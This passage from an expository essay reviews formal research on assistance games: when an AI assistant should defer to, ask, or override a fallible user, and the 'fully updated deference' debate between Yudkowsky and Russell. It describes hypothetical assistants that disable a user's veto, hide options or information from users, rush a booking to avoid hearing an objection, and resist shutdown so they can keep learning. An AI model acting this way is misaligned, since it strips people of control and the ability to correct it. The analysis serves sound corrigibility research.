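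In the extreme case, where E[π′(U)] is below zero, the assistant never waits, and this doesn't depend on its beliefs being normally distributed. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)]E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

and for normal beliefs the covariance is exactly σ²E[π′(U)]. The first term on the right is never more than the value of the assistant's best alternative. If the covariance is negative, meaning that she tends to approve the worse plans, waiting must come out behind.

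A user can meet this condition while being right nearly all the time. Suppose a plan is worth +1 or −1 with probability 45% each, and +50 or −50 with probability 5% each. The user always judges the small plans correctly and always gets the large ones backwards. She is right nine times out of ten, but waiting for her is worth 0.45 − 2.5 = −2.05, while switching off is worth 0, so the assistant does better to switch itself off. Because the plans average zero, the assistant has no prior reason to prefer acting to switching off, and it would have waited for a user whose mistakes were random, however noisy she was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe E[π′] as, loosely, a measure of the user's rationality. It measures rationality only in a sense that weights each mistake by its size, so a user who is usually right can still score low. The Boltzmann model excludes this pattern by construction.

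### When the assistant doesn't know about the bias

In all of these cases, the assistant decides based on the bias it believes she has, but what happens next depends on her actual bias, which can differ from that belief in either direction.

In the confident version, an assistant that knows the user has b = 20 books without asking, which gives her 40 units on average. An assistant that assumes she is perfectly rational asks first, and she gets 38.5 on average. She loses 1.5 units because of the mistaken assumption, but she stays in control and no bad hotel is booked. However, the assistant learns the wrong thing from her refusals. The hotels she refuses are worth 5 to her on average, but the assistant concludes that they are worth −5 and will use that estimate in later decisions.

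The opposite error is to assume that a perfectly rational user is too cautious. The assistant then books without asking, and she gets 40 instead of 40.5, which is the smaller of the two losses in value. But in 10 of every 100 proposals, the assistant now books a bad hotel that she would have refused. A designer who cares mainly about the off switch should therefore worry more about an assistant that assumes biases the user doesn't have than about one that misses real ones, at least for a single decision.

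Knowing about the user's bias changes less when she is lenient. An assistant that knows she approves anything above −20 no longer treats her yes as proof that a hotel is good, but it still goes ahead because the hotels she approves are good on average. Knowing about her leniency would help only if the assistant had another option in doubtful cases, such as describing the drawbacks more plainly before she answers.

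A model of the user's bias is one more component that designers have to get right. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, treat misspecification as a real problem but not a decisive one, because any method can fail if its builders implement it wrongly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a stricter standard in *New paper*, its announcement of Carey's work. It considers it important to study systems that would obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module worked, even if the prior or the reward model was wrong. The hotel calculations don't meet that standard, because a wrong belief about the user is enough to take the switch away from a person who would have used it perfectly.

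### A rational user who knows less than the assistant

An assistant can also think the user is making a mistake when she isn't, because it has information she lacks. The original game rules this out by giving her all the relevant knowledge. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), each player sees only part of the situation. Both players still want the same outcome, the user is perfectly rational, and there is no penalty for asking her.

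In their main example, a user wants to delete some files and the assistant writes code to do it. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to suit only the old version (legacy code) or only the new one (modern code), and only the assistant knows that. Running it has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
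|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks, so she learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0 she faces +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she approves. Over all four cases the two players get 1 on average.

When the assistant has legacy code, this sensible user seems to choose wrongly every time. She refuses the code on version 1.0, where it is worth +3, and approves it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1, so r⁺ and r⁻ in the notation above are both zero. Waiting for her is worth −0.5 and running the code is worth 1, so the assistant runs it. With modern code her choices are always right, so the assistant asks her. This policy yields 1.75 on average, and Garber and colleagues prove that no policy does better, even though this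 one denies a perfectly rational user a veto over half of the assistant's proposals.

Unlike a biased user, she would choose correctly if she knew what the assistant knows. If it could tell her which kind of code it had written, she would approve the +3 and the +5 and refuse the rest, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is always a best policy in which it defers every time. Informing this user is therefore better than overruling her, but someone who refuses whatever is unfamiliar may still refuse after the explanation.

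Partly improving the user's information can raise the average payoff but reduce her control. In a variant of the example there are three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two kinds of code, A and B. Code A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and code B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the user can see only the first digit of her version, the best policy is for the assistant to ask every time. She approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, where she can now avoid the crash on 1.0 and still take the gain on 1.1. The average rises to 1.33, but in one case out of six the assistant now runs code worth −2 without her approval. No harmful code ran when she could see only the first digit.

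Giving the assistant less information, or a few more possible messages to send, can also make it defer less. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* includes games in which adding one possible message takes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

Garber and colleagues argue that these results matter even though the policies in question are by definition the best for the user, because "best" is measured by the model's payoff function, which may leave out part of what she cares about. They show that a rational user is not enough for the off-switch guarantee, but they leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

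### Users who miss what a request implies

In the file example, the assistant asks only about modern code, so a user who knows its policy can infer from the request that the code is modern. Many people would not make that inference. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a user who decides using only her own information and ignores what the request implies. In the full version, they cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps ahead about other players, which fits this model. Giving such a user more information can make the average outcome worse, so an assistant working for her could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

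*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a case in which the missed inference does serious harm. A warehouse robot is about to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and the load will probably fall. The floor operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of some such hazard, and the retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Her expected value for the retrieval is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot proceed even if it asked. She would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the load comes down.

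Her calculation is correct given what she knows, but she fails to infer anything from the robot's request. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it, and the outcome would be −100 instead of −840. Part of the harm also comes from the design of Tong's game, in which the robot can only proceed or ask. In the original off-switch game, it could also have cancelled the plan itself.

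## Asking and observing: the incentive to gather information from an imperfect user

In the off-switch game, asking the user means letting her decide, because the plan stops if she says no. An assistant can also ask a question and keep the decision for itself. It might ask whether she likes old buildings, or look at the hotels she has chosen before, and then book whichever hotel seems best. The argument for expecting this behaviour relies on a theorem that holds however many mistakes the user makes, but the theorem guarantees less than it seems to.

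### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to do worse by learning something before it decides, as long as the learning is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose the assistant can choose among several actions a and will first hear one of several answers s. Then

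Σ P(s) × max E[U(a) | s] ≥ max E[U(a)]

The left side is the average value of hearing the answer and then taking the best action, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Call the best action without an answer a*. The assistant can still choose a* whatever it hears, so its best action after each answer is at least as good as a*. Averaged over all the answers, a* is worth the same as it was at the start. Free information therefore never has negative value, and it has zero value if a* remains the best action after every possible answer.

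Good's inequality also covers information from an unreliable user. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared signals by asking whether one is a garbled copy of the other. Anyone with the clean signal could produce the garbled one by adding random errors, without knowing the truth, so the garbled signal can't be worth more than the clean one. By Good's inequality, it also can't be worth less than zero. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to agents who aren't certain what they have observed, such as an assistant that half-heard a reply.

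### Listening without obeying

In the confident version of the hotel example, the assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to the user. If her answer is wrong 5% of the time, asking and obeying has an expected value of 0.95 × 40.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 38.45, while booking without asking has an expected value of 40. An assistant that must obey her answer therefore has an incentive not to ask.

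Now suppose the assistant hears her answer before deciding. She says no 14% of the time, and about two thirds of those refusals are correct. After a refusal, the booking is still worth about 11 units on average, because a good hotel is worth 45 on average and a bad one −5. So the assistant books anyway, even though it thinks she is probably right.

| Her error rate | Value of asking and obeying | Value of asking and then deciding | What the assistant does after a "no" if it can decide |
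|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5 | 40.5 | cancels |
| 1% | 40.09 | 40.09 | cancels |
| 5% | 38.45 | 40 | books |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | books |

The third column never falls below 40, as the theorem requires. But once obeying her is no longer beneficial, asking has no value, because her answer no longer changes what happens. Neth explains the gap between the two columns by pointing out that deferring provides information but also removes an option, since an assistant that defers can't book after she refuses.

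Good's theorem therefore protects the quality of the assistant's decisions but doesn't give the user control over them. Still, if her errors are independent, two refusals in a row would persuade the assistant to cancel, so asking twice is worth 0.35 units even though asking once is worth nothing. An assistant that evaluated each question separately would miss this. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because someone who is deceiving herself about what she can afford will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

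Information from a user can be valuable even when obeying her would be harmful. The last section described a user who judges small plans correctly but gets the few very large ones backwards, so deferring to her verdict is worth −2.05. If the assistant knows this about her, it can ask for her verdict and do the opposite, which is worth +2.05. Her bias removes the assistant's incentive to defer but leaves its incentive to ask intact. Doing the opposite of what she says improves her average outcome if the assistant is right about the bias, but few people would call that a safety benefit.

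### Assistants that would rather not know

Neth argues that assistants might not value information at all. Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that real machines will meet either condition.

Designers might want an assistant to be cautious, giving extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a decision theory of this kind, and agents that follow it sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them. In one illustrative case, a hotel is worth 2 to the user with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, and when asked whether to book it, she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The cautious assistant starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability, so it values booking at −1 + 0.9² × 3 = 1.43. If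 she said no, the chance that the hotel is good would fall to 50%. Booking would then be worth −1 + 0.5² × 3 = −0.25, and the assistant would cancel.

If the assistant asked her, the result would be 2 with probability 81%, 0 with probability 18% and −1 with probability 1%, which it values at −1 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.81² × 2 = 1.29. That is less than 1.43, so it prefers not to hear her answer. If she rang to object, it would cancel, so it has a reason to finish the booking before she rings. An assistant that maximised expected utility would listen to her in the same situation and then book whatever she said.

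Assistants with imprecise probabilities, which hold a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number, can also refuse information. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's theorem doesn't hold for them under plausible existing decision theories, although the result depends on how the assistant plans a sequence of choices.

An assistant may also be uncertain about its own updating. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will approximate it, and Neth argues that a sophisticated system would account for this. The calculation is the same as for a user who makes mistakes. In the confident hotel example, suppose the assistant puts the chance that it would act on the reverse of a perfect user's answer above 1.2%. It would then prefer to book at once rather than hear the answer. Planning to ignore the answer wouldn't help, because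 the error would be in how the assistant reacts to it.

These failures come from the assistant's design and would occur even with a perfectly rational user. A designer could avoid some of them by not building risk-averse assistants. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their machines to be sensitive to it too.

Neth's other objection is that the user's signals may mislead the assistant. He thinks designers couldn't sensibly program it to ignore this possibility. A machine that can't allow for people misrepresenting what they want would do badly at tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, so people are unlikely to use it for anything important. An assistant that does allow for misleading signals still has reason to listen to the user, but not always to do as she says, which Neth doesn't find very reassuring.

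### When questions take effort

Good's theorem applies only to free information, but questions interrupt people. The earlier game with a penalty on messages showed that this interruption can be enough to stop an assistant from asking even a perfectly rational user.

Effort and error compound each other. If answering costs the user c, the fixed error rate at which asking still pays falls to

(min(G, L) − c) / (G + L)

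where G and L are again the expected gain from good plans and the expected loss from bad ones. For hotels worth between −40 and 60, the limit without any effort is 31%. If answering takes 3 units of effort, it is 19%. An assistant may therefore put up with a user who often errs, or with one who hates being asked, and still stop consulting someone who is moderately prone to both.

A question about general tastes can be well worth the effort, since one answer about old buildings helps with every later booking. The assistant can also learn without asking, by watching what the user chooses anyway. This takes no extra effort from her, but what the assistant learns is only as good as its model of how she chooses.

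### A user who is still finding out what she likes

The standard assistance game assumes that the user fully knows her own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. It adapts the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error in which a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. In the paper's version, the user proposes an option, the assistant decides which option to take, and only the user experiences the result. The assistant has to infer what she likes from proposals she makes while she is still learning it herself.

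If she already knew her tastes and proposed her favourite more often than anything else, the assistant could choose whatever she proposed most often. Chan and colleagues prove that it would then make only finitely many mistakes on average. The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning her tastes. Suppose she tries a new restaurant, has an unlucky evening and goes back to her usual place. An assistant that copies her most frequent choice will keep her there, and she'll never discover that the new place is better.

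A better assistant helps the user explore. In one variant of the game, the assistant can either choose for the user or let her choose. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to play the assistant. It learned to try the options on her behalf at first, so that her later choices would be more informative, then let her choose for a while to see what she favoured, and finally settle on her apparent favourite.

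The simulated users followed five different learning strategies, and each user chose among four options over 50 rounds. An option gave a reward of either 1 or 0 each time it was chosen. The table shows the change in total reward compared with leaving the user alone, first for an assistant trained with the user's actual strategy, and then for one that assumed she already knew her tastes and made occasional slips.

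| How the simulated user learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

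With the wrong model, help was worse than no help for four of the five users. Assuming a user who learns, but in the wrong way, also did damage in many cases. (The loss in the last row, even with the right model, reflects imperfect training.)

This is consistent with Good's theorem, even though watching someone is free, because the theorem concerns what an agent expects by its own probabilities. An assistant with a false model of the user expects to gain from watching her and can lose. Chan and colleagues measured this. For three of the five strategies, an assistant that wrongly assumed that a learner already knew her own tastes had a worse estimate of the true payoffs after watching five choices than before it started.

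The user who switches after every loss is a poor decision-maker, because she keeps leaving good options after one bad result, but she gained the most from help. Each proposal she makes reveals whether the last result was good, so the assistant can reconstruct all her past results. With its help, she lost 3.5 units of reward over the game compared with always taking the best option. The best strategy playing alone lost 3.2. Across strategies, the more the user's first five choices revealed about the best option, the less reward the pair lost (a correlation of −0.82). The assistant needs behaviour that is informative and correctly modelled, which has little to do with how well the user would do alone.

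All of these users were simulated, and real people may follow none of the five strategies. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extended the model to users who are too afraid of losses, and let the robot see the rewards. They report that a robot with a model of this bias can correct for it, though their evaluation was brief.

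### Hiding information from a user who makes mistakes

An assistant that learns from a user's choices may also control what she sees when she makes them. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that shares her goals exactly would ever keep information from her. They count an action as interference if it gives her a less informative view, in Blackwell's sense, than another action that has the same effect on the world.

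In one example, a user has to run a terminal command with one of two settings. One setting is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the better setting and how much better it is, or a summary, which gives only the better setting. A perfectly rational user does equally well with the manual or the summary.

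A Boltzmann user with β = 1 does better with the summary than with the manual. With the summary, she chooses between 0 and an average of 4, picks wrongly only 2% of the time, and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7, but she errs 27% of the time when it is worth 1, so her average is 3.86. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that whoever receives the information then chooses the best option. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every noise level above zero there is a game in which the best assistant must hide something from such a user, even if neither player has any private information.

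The effect depends on the stakes. If the same user's choices were ten times as noisy, she would get 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because a very noisy user needs to know when a decision is important enough to take care over. The example also relies heavily on the Boltzmann formula, in which people err more often when they know that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

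They also simulated a choice among five products. The user sees one part of each product's value. The assistant sees the other part for only two of the products, and it can hide products before she chooses. When her choices were close to random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which left her only one to select. With a more careful user, the assistant did better to hide fewer, because hiding a product also meant losing the benefit of what she knew about it. If we measured deference only by whether she approved the outcome, the assistant would count as deferring to her even when it left her one option.

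An assistant may also have two reasons to interfere with what a user sees even when she makes no mistakes. If it can't send messages, it may remove incompatible software versions from a list so that she picks one that works. It may also disguise a choice to learn what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing. The assistant wants to know whether she prefers machines built for graphics processors, so it makes one look like a graphics machine and sees which she picks. Both reasons would disappear if the user and the assistant could tell each other everything without delay or misunderstanding. In practice they can't, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can talk. They suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

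### Users who teach

A user can also make her preferences easier to infer. In the paperclip example at the start, a user who slightly preferred staples made one of each item because that sent the assistant a clearer signal. Researchers call such a user pedagogic, while a literal user just does what is best for the task. A pragmatic assistant expects to be taught and interprets the user's actions as deliberate signals.

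*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what teaching can achieve, using an example in which a user and a robot build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player has one more to add. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the user wants A, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants B.

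The user wants shape A and puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wants A would always do this and someone who wants B would do it half the time, so its belief in A rises from 20% to 33%. It still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also completes B, so she can't get shape A either way. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help the robot, because 33% is already the limit for a perfectly rational literal user.

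A pragmatic robot also considers what the user would have done if she had a different goal. Someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, since that is just as good for building B and makes her goal clear. So the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy whenever every goal has its own signal and the user can send it without losing anything. The robot learns the goal in a single step, and the calculation is as quick as planning for a known goal.

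The user needs considerable skill for this to work. She has to anticipate how a literal robot would interpret each move and always act on the difference, however slight. The proof takes the limit in which she makes no errors. Under the paper's formulas, noise in her choices quickly weakens the signal. Suppose the literal robot she imagines also makes noisy choices, with β = 1. If her choices are only a quarter as noisy, a block at the side raises the real robot's belief in A from 20% to 62%, and it builds the right shape. If they are just as noisy, the belief rises only to 31%, and it builds the wrong one. The paper's validation uses this block example and no human subjects.

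Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask even more of the user in their repeated game. Like the assistant, she has to follow an algorithm, which works out good strategies for both players in each round and then plays her half. In the long run, the two algorithms guarantee the pair about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more.

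People may not be teaching at all. If the user wants B and puts her block at the side because either place would do, the pragmatic robot builds A. Scoring the block game as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do, with 2 points for the right shape, gives these averages for a robot that begins 80% sure of B:

| | User teaches | User just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Robot reads her literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |

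Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this ordering is general. In any game with a shared payoff, a teaching user with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal user with a pragmatic robot. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal user, so she can't do better with a pragmatic one. A teaching user does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal user does.

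"Literal or Pedagogic Human? Analyzing Human Model Misspecification in Objective Learning" used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner was watching and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. A literal robot, which assumes people are not trying to teach, inferred the rules at least as accurately in both groups as a pragmatic robot, which assumes they are, though the difference was not statistically significant among the people trying to teach. The teaching model fit only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. That variation alone didn't explain the pragmatic robot's poor results, and giving it a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't improve its inferences.

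Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy is not the only consideration. A pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the user does, so she can steer it to either shape whatever its prior belief, while a literal robot that starts out confident enough in B will build B every time. In the table, the literal robot's 1.6 comes entirely from users who wanted B, and those who wanted A score nothing. The pragmatic robot gives every user a way to get what she wants, but a user who doesn't know that her choice of position is a signal can send the wrong one.

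## Deference over many orders, as the assistant learns

Most users give an assistant a long series of ordinary orders, some of them mistaken, without deliberately trying to teach it. Each order adds to what the assistant knows about the user's preferences, so any single order carries less weight over time. An assistant that obeys on the first day may therefore have good reason to disobey on the hundredth. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out how far obedience falls and when this benefits the user.

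### Obedience and the advantage of disobeying

Their model, the supervision POMDP, is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that can't see everything relevant to its choice. Here the assistant can't see θ, the user's preferences. At each step the user orders an action. The assistant sees the order and the state of the world, and either follows the order or does something else.

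The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features. A hotel's features might be its price, its distance from the station and how quiet it is, and θ is the list of weights the user puts on them. A rational user always orders the action with the highest reward, and a noisy one follows the Boltzmann formula. Either user's orders depend only on the current situation and θ, so she neither learns nor tries to teach the assistant. Milli and colleagues mostly study a repeated game in which each situation is independent of the one before, so the assistant gains nothing by experimenting.

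They measure obedience, which is the probability that the assistant does what the user ordered, and the autonomy advantage, which is the expected reward from what the assistant does minus the expected reward from what the user ordered. They write the autonomy advantage as Δ, but it runs in the opposite direction to the incentive to defer, since a positive value means that disobeying increases expected reward. An assistant that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so an assistant has to disobey sometimes to do better than its user.

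The best assistant computes the posterior mean of θ given her orders so far and takes the action that scores highest under those average weights. Because the orders are free information, Good's theorem implies that its expected advantage is not negative in any round.

Milli and colleagues then prove that the best assistant obeys every order if and only if the user is perfectly rational. If she never errs, her latest order is the best action for every θ that her orders have not ruled out, so it is also best on average. The assistant therefore obeys, however much it has learned. Conversely, if the assistant's prior doesn't rule out the true θ, the best assistant eventually learns it and then avoids every loss the user's errors would have caused. An assistant that always obeys avoids none of these losses, so the best assistant can always obey only if her errors lose her nothing.

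The one-shot theorem extends to any number of orders, and the assistant does not always obey a user who is less than perfectly rational. As it learns from a noisy user, the share of her orders it obeys falls towards the share that are optimal, and its advantage over always obeying rises towards the full amount that her mistakes would have lost.

### Noisier users gain more, but later

A small example shows how the two quantities change. Each evening the assistant can book a quiet hotel or a central one. The user values one kind at 1 and the other at 0, and the assistant starts with no idea which. The best assistant books whichever kind she has ordered more often, counting the current order. The table compares users who order the right kind 90% and 60% of the time.

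| Orders so far | Obedience, 90% user | Advantage, 90% user | Obedience, 60% user | Advantage, 60% user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.07 | 76% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 11 | 90% | 0.10 | 65% | 0.15 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.10 | 60% | 0.38 |

The careful user gets nearly all of her benefit within five orders. The careless user has almost four times as much to gain, but the assistant needs far more orders from her because it learns less about what she wants from each one.

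Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. At the start of each run they drew θ, a list of ten weights, from a standard normal distribution. In every round they drew ten new features for each of ten possible actions, and the simulated user chose her order with β = 2, so she ordered an action about 2.7 times as often as one worth 2 units less. The assistant earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage approached the maximum possible. Its obedience fell until it followed only her optimal orders. With a noisier user, the advantage ended higher but took longer to reach that level.

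The user with the worst judgement therefore ends up with the least obedient assistant. In the hotel example, the assistant eventually overrides four in ten of the careless user's orders, and if its model of her is right, those are the orders she got wrong.

### The benefit of the doubt

Averaging over every possible θ often takes too much computation, so Milli and colleagues also study methods that need less. The most important is maximum likelihood, in which the assistant picks the θ that makes the user's orders most probable and ignores its prior beliefs.

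This assistant obeys her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Multiplying those weights by a large number makes her seem to care more, so the Boltzmann formula gives the order a probability close to 1. The probability never quite reaches 1, so the proof caps the size of the weights. So if some assistant that acts on an estimate of θ would obey the first order, the maximum-likelihood assistant does too.

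The best assistant offers no such guarantee. Suppose it starts out 95% sure that the user wants quiet hotels, and her first order is for a central one. If it thinks she orders correctly 90% of the time, it is still 68% sure that she wants quiet, and it books a quiet hotel. If it thinks she orders correctly 99% of the time, it books the central one. A maximum-likelihood assistant ignores its initial 95% belief and books the central one in both cases.

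### Wrong noise level, missing features, extra features

The same example shows why a wrong belief about the user's noise level, β, changes what the best assistant does. If the assistant assumes a higher β, it treats her orders as weaker evidence and relies more on its prior. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood assistant does. Under the Boltzmann formula, the probability of her orders depends only on the ratio θ/β. If the assistant assumes twice the true β, its estimate of θ doubles, but the ranking of the actions stays the same.

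Milli and colleagues conclude that an approximation may be safer than the optimal policy. They also suggest that this explains why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is maximum likelihood with β set to 1, works well in practice. But the result covers only wrong assumptions about the amount of noise. Her errors must still have the Boltzmann form, and the estimated weights are still off by the same factor as β. An assistant that assumed twice the true β would think that everything mattered twice as much to her. This wouldn't change how it ranks hotels, but it would matter when the assistant compares the value of a better booking with her trouble in answering a question.

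A wrong list of features does more damage. Milli and colleagues tested a maximum-likelihood assistant whose model either left out features the user cared about or included irrelevant ones. With extra features, the assistant was more obedient than it would have been with the right model, but it eventually reached the maximum advantage because it could learn to give the irrelevant features no weight. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the user would have done better with a machine that simply followed her orders.

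Suppose a user orders the assistant to book a hotel because it has a lift, but the assistant's model of her preferences doesn't include lifts. The assistant can explain the order only as a preference for something else the hotel offers or as a mistake. As it grows more confident about how much she values the features in its model, it treats more of these orders as mistakes. An extra feature, by contrast, gives it one more way to explain her orders. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model.

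An assistant with too simple a model can't make sense of some orders. Suppose price is the only feature, and the hotels on offer are cheap, mid-priced and expensive. A positive weight on price makes the expensive hotel best and a negative weight makes the cheap one best, but no weight makes the mid-priced one strictly best. So if a user wants the mid-priced hotel and orders it, the assistant has no reason to book it, even on the first evening.

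### A test for a wrong model

Milli and colleagues turn this failure into a warning sign. If the model is adequate, a maximum-likelihood assistant should agree with nearly every order when it looks at that order alone. So they have the assistant obey for an initial period, which is ten orders in their simulation. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received. If it would have agreed nearly every time, it starts acting on its own estimate. If not, it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. (Their text says the test needs undominated orders, meaning those that are best for some θ, to be rare. The argument needs the opposite.)

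In the simulations, this assistant did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood assistant when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. The test depends on the special way maximum likelihood treats a first order, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple test for the optimal assistant.

The test can detect a model that is much too simple, but not one that lacks a single feature, and it can't detect a user who is biased or inconsistent. With ten options and nine or more features, some set of weights will practically always make any given option the best, so in the paper's set-up an assistant missing only one of the ten features would still agree with every order and pass. The test also looks at each order separately. The user whose choices of cuisine go round in a circle would pass, because a simple taste explains each choice on its own. The user who refuses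 every unfamiliar restaurant would also pass, as long as familiarity is one of the features.

Milli and colleagues conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them lean towards obedience. One way is to have the assistant obey unconditionally in some rounds and decide for itself in the rest, reducing the share of unconditional obedience to zero over time. The assistant still reaches the maximum advantage, but it takes longer.

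### Fully updated deference

In the supervision model, the assistant learns only from orders, which the user gives anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that the user's verdict is also the only source of information in their off-switch game. They wrote that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

In the hotel example, the booking is worth between −40 and 60 and the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, so letting her decide is worth 15.4 on average. An assistant that removed her veto and found out in some other way exactly what the hotel is worth to her would get 18 on average, minus the cost of finding out. It would remove the veto if that cost were below 2.6. With a perfectly rational user, letting her decide is already worth 18, so for a single plan the assistant would gain nothing by removing her veto.

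Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presses a broader version of this objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an example and prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) developed assistance games. In the example, a machine assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to the off switch, which rules out blue paperclips. If the machine guesses between the other two, it will be right half the time. If it accepts shutdown, people will pursue what they really want, which is better if they would achieve more than half of what the machine could. With a million possibilities left instead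 of two, a guess would almost certainly be wrong, and shutdown would look even better.

But the machine can also resist shutdown, find out which possibility is true and then act on it. That is worth nearly the maximum, so it beats shutdown unless people would do almost as well without the machine. A machine that expects to learn this much later has a reason to protect itself now. (The comparison depends on what people would do after pressing the switch. They might repair the machine and restart it, which would make shutdown more attractive to a machine that shared their goals.)

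This can happen while the machine is still uncertain. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a forum post, argues that an agent's caution comes from how much it expects to learn, not from how unsure it is. If it expects no future observation to change its beliefs, it treats the average of the utility functions it considers possible as a fixed objective. The post adds that the information an agent expects to gain while following its own policy falls to zero fairly quickly.

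An assistant can sometimes stop deferring without causing harm. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a "delayed specification" game, in which the assistant learns nothing about the true reward until a set time and then learns it exactly. After that, it should follow the best policy for that reward. The danger is that an assistant will do the same with the wrong reward.

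Russell made two replies to Yudkowsky. In the example, the machine resists shutdown so it can keep observing. First, Russell sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might be harmful, because it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, the machine is uncertain whether people would allow it, so by the off-switch argument it has a reason to ask. Second, he argues that a machine can become certain of something terrible only if its prior gave no probability to anything better. If the prior excludes the truth but includes something close to it, so that people get 99.9% of what they could have had, the machine would still serve them far better than their own efforts.

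Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that any rule people currently know how to write down would leave the machine's average estimate far from human values at that point. And even a perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want but that they couldn't switch off. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

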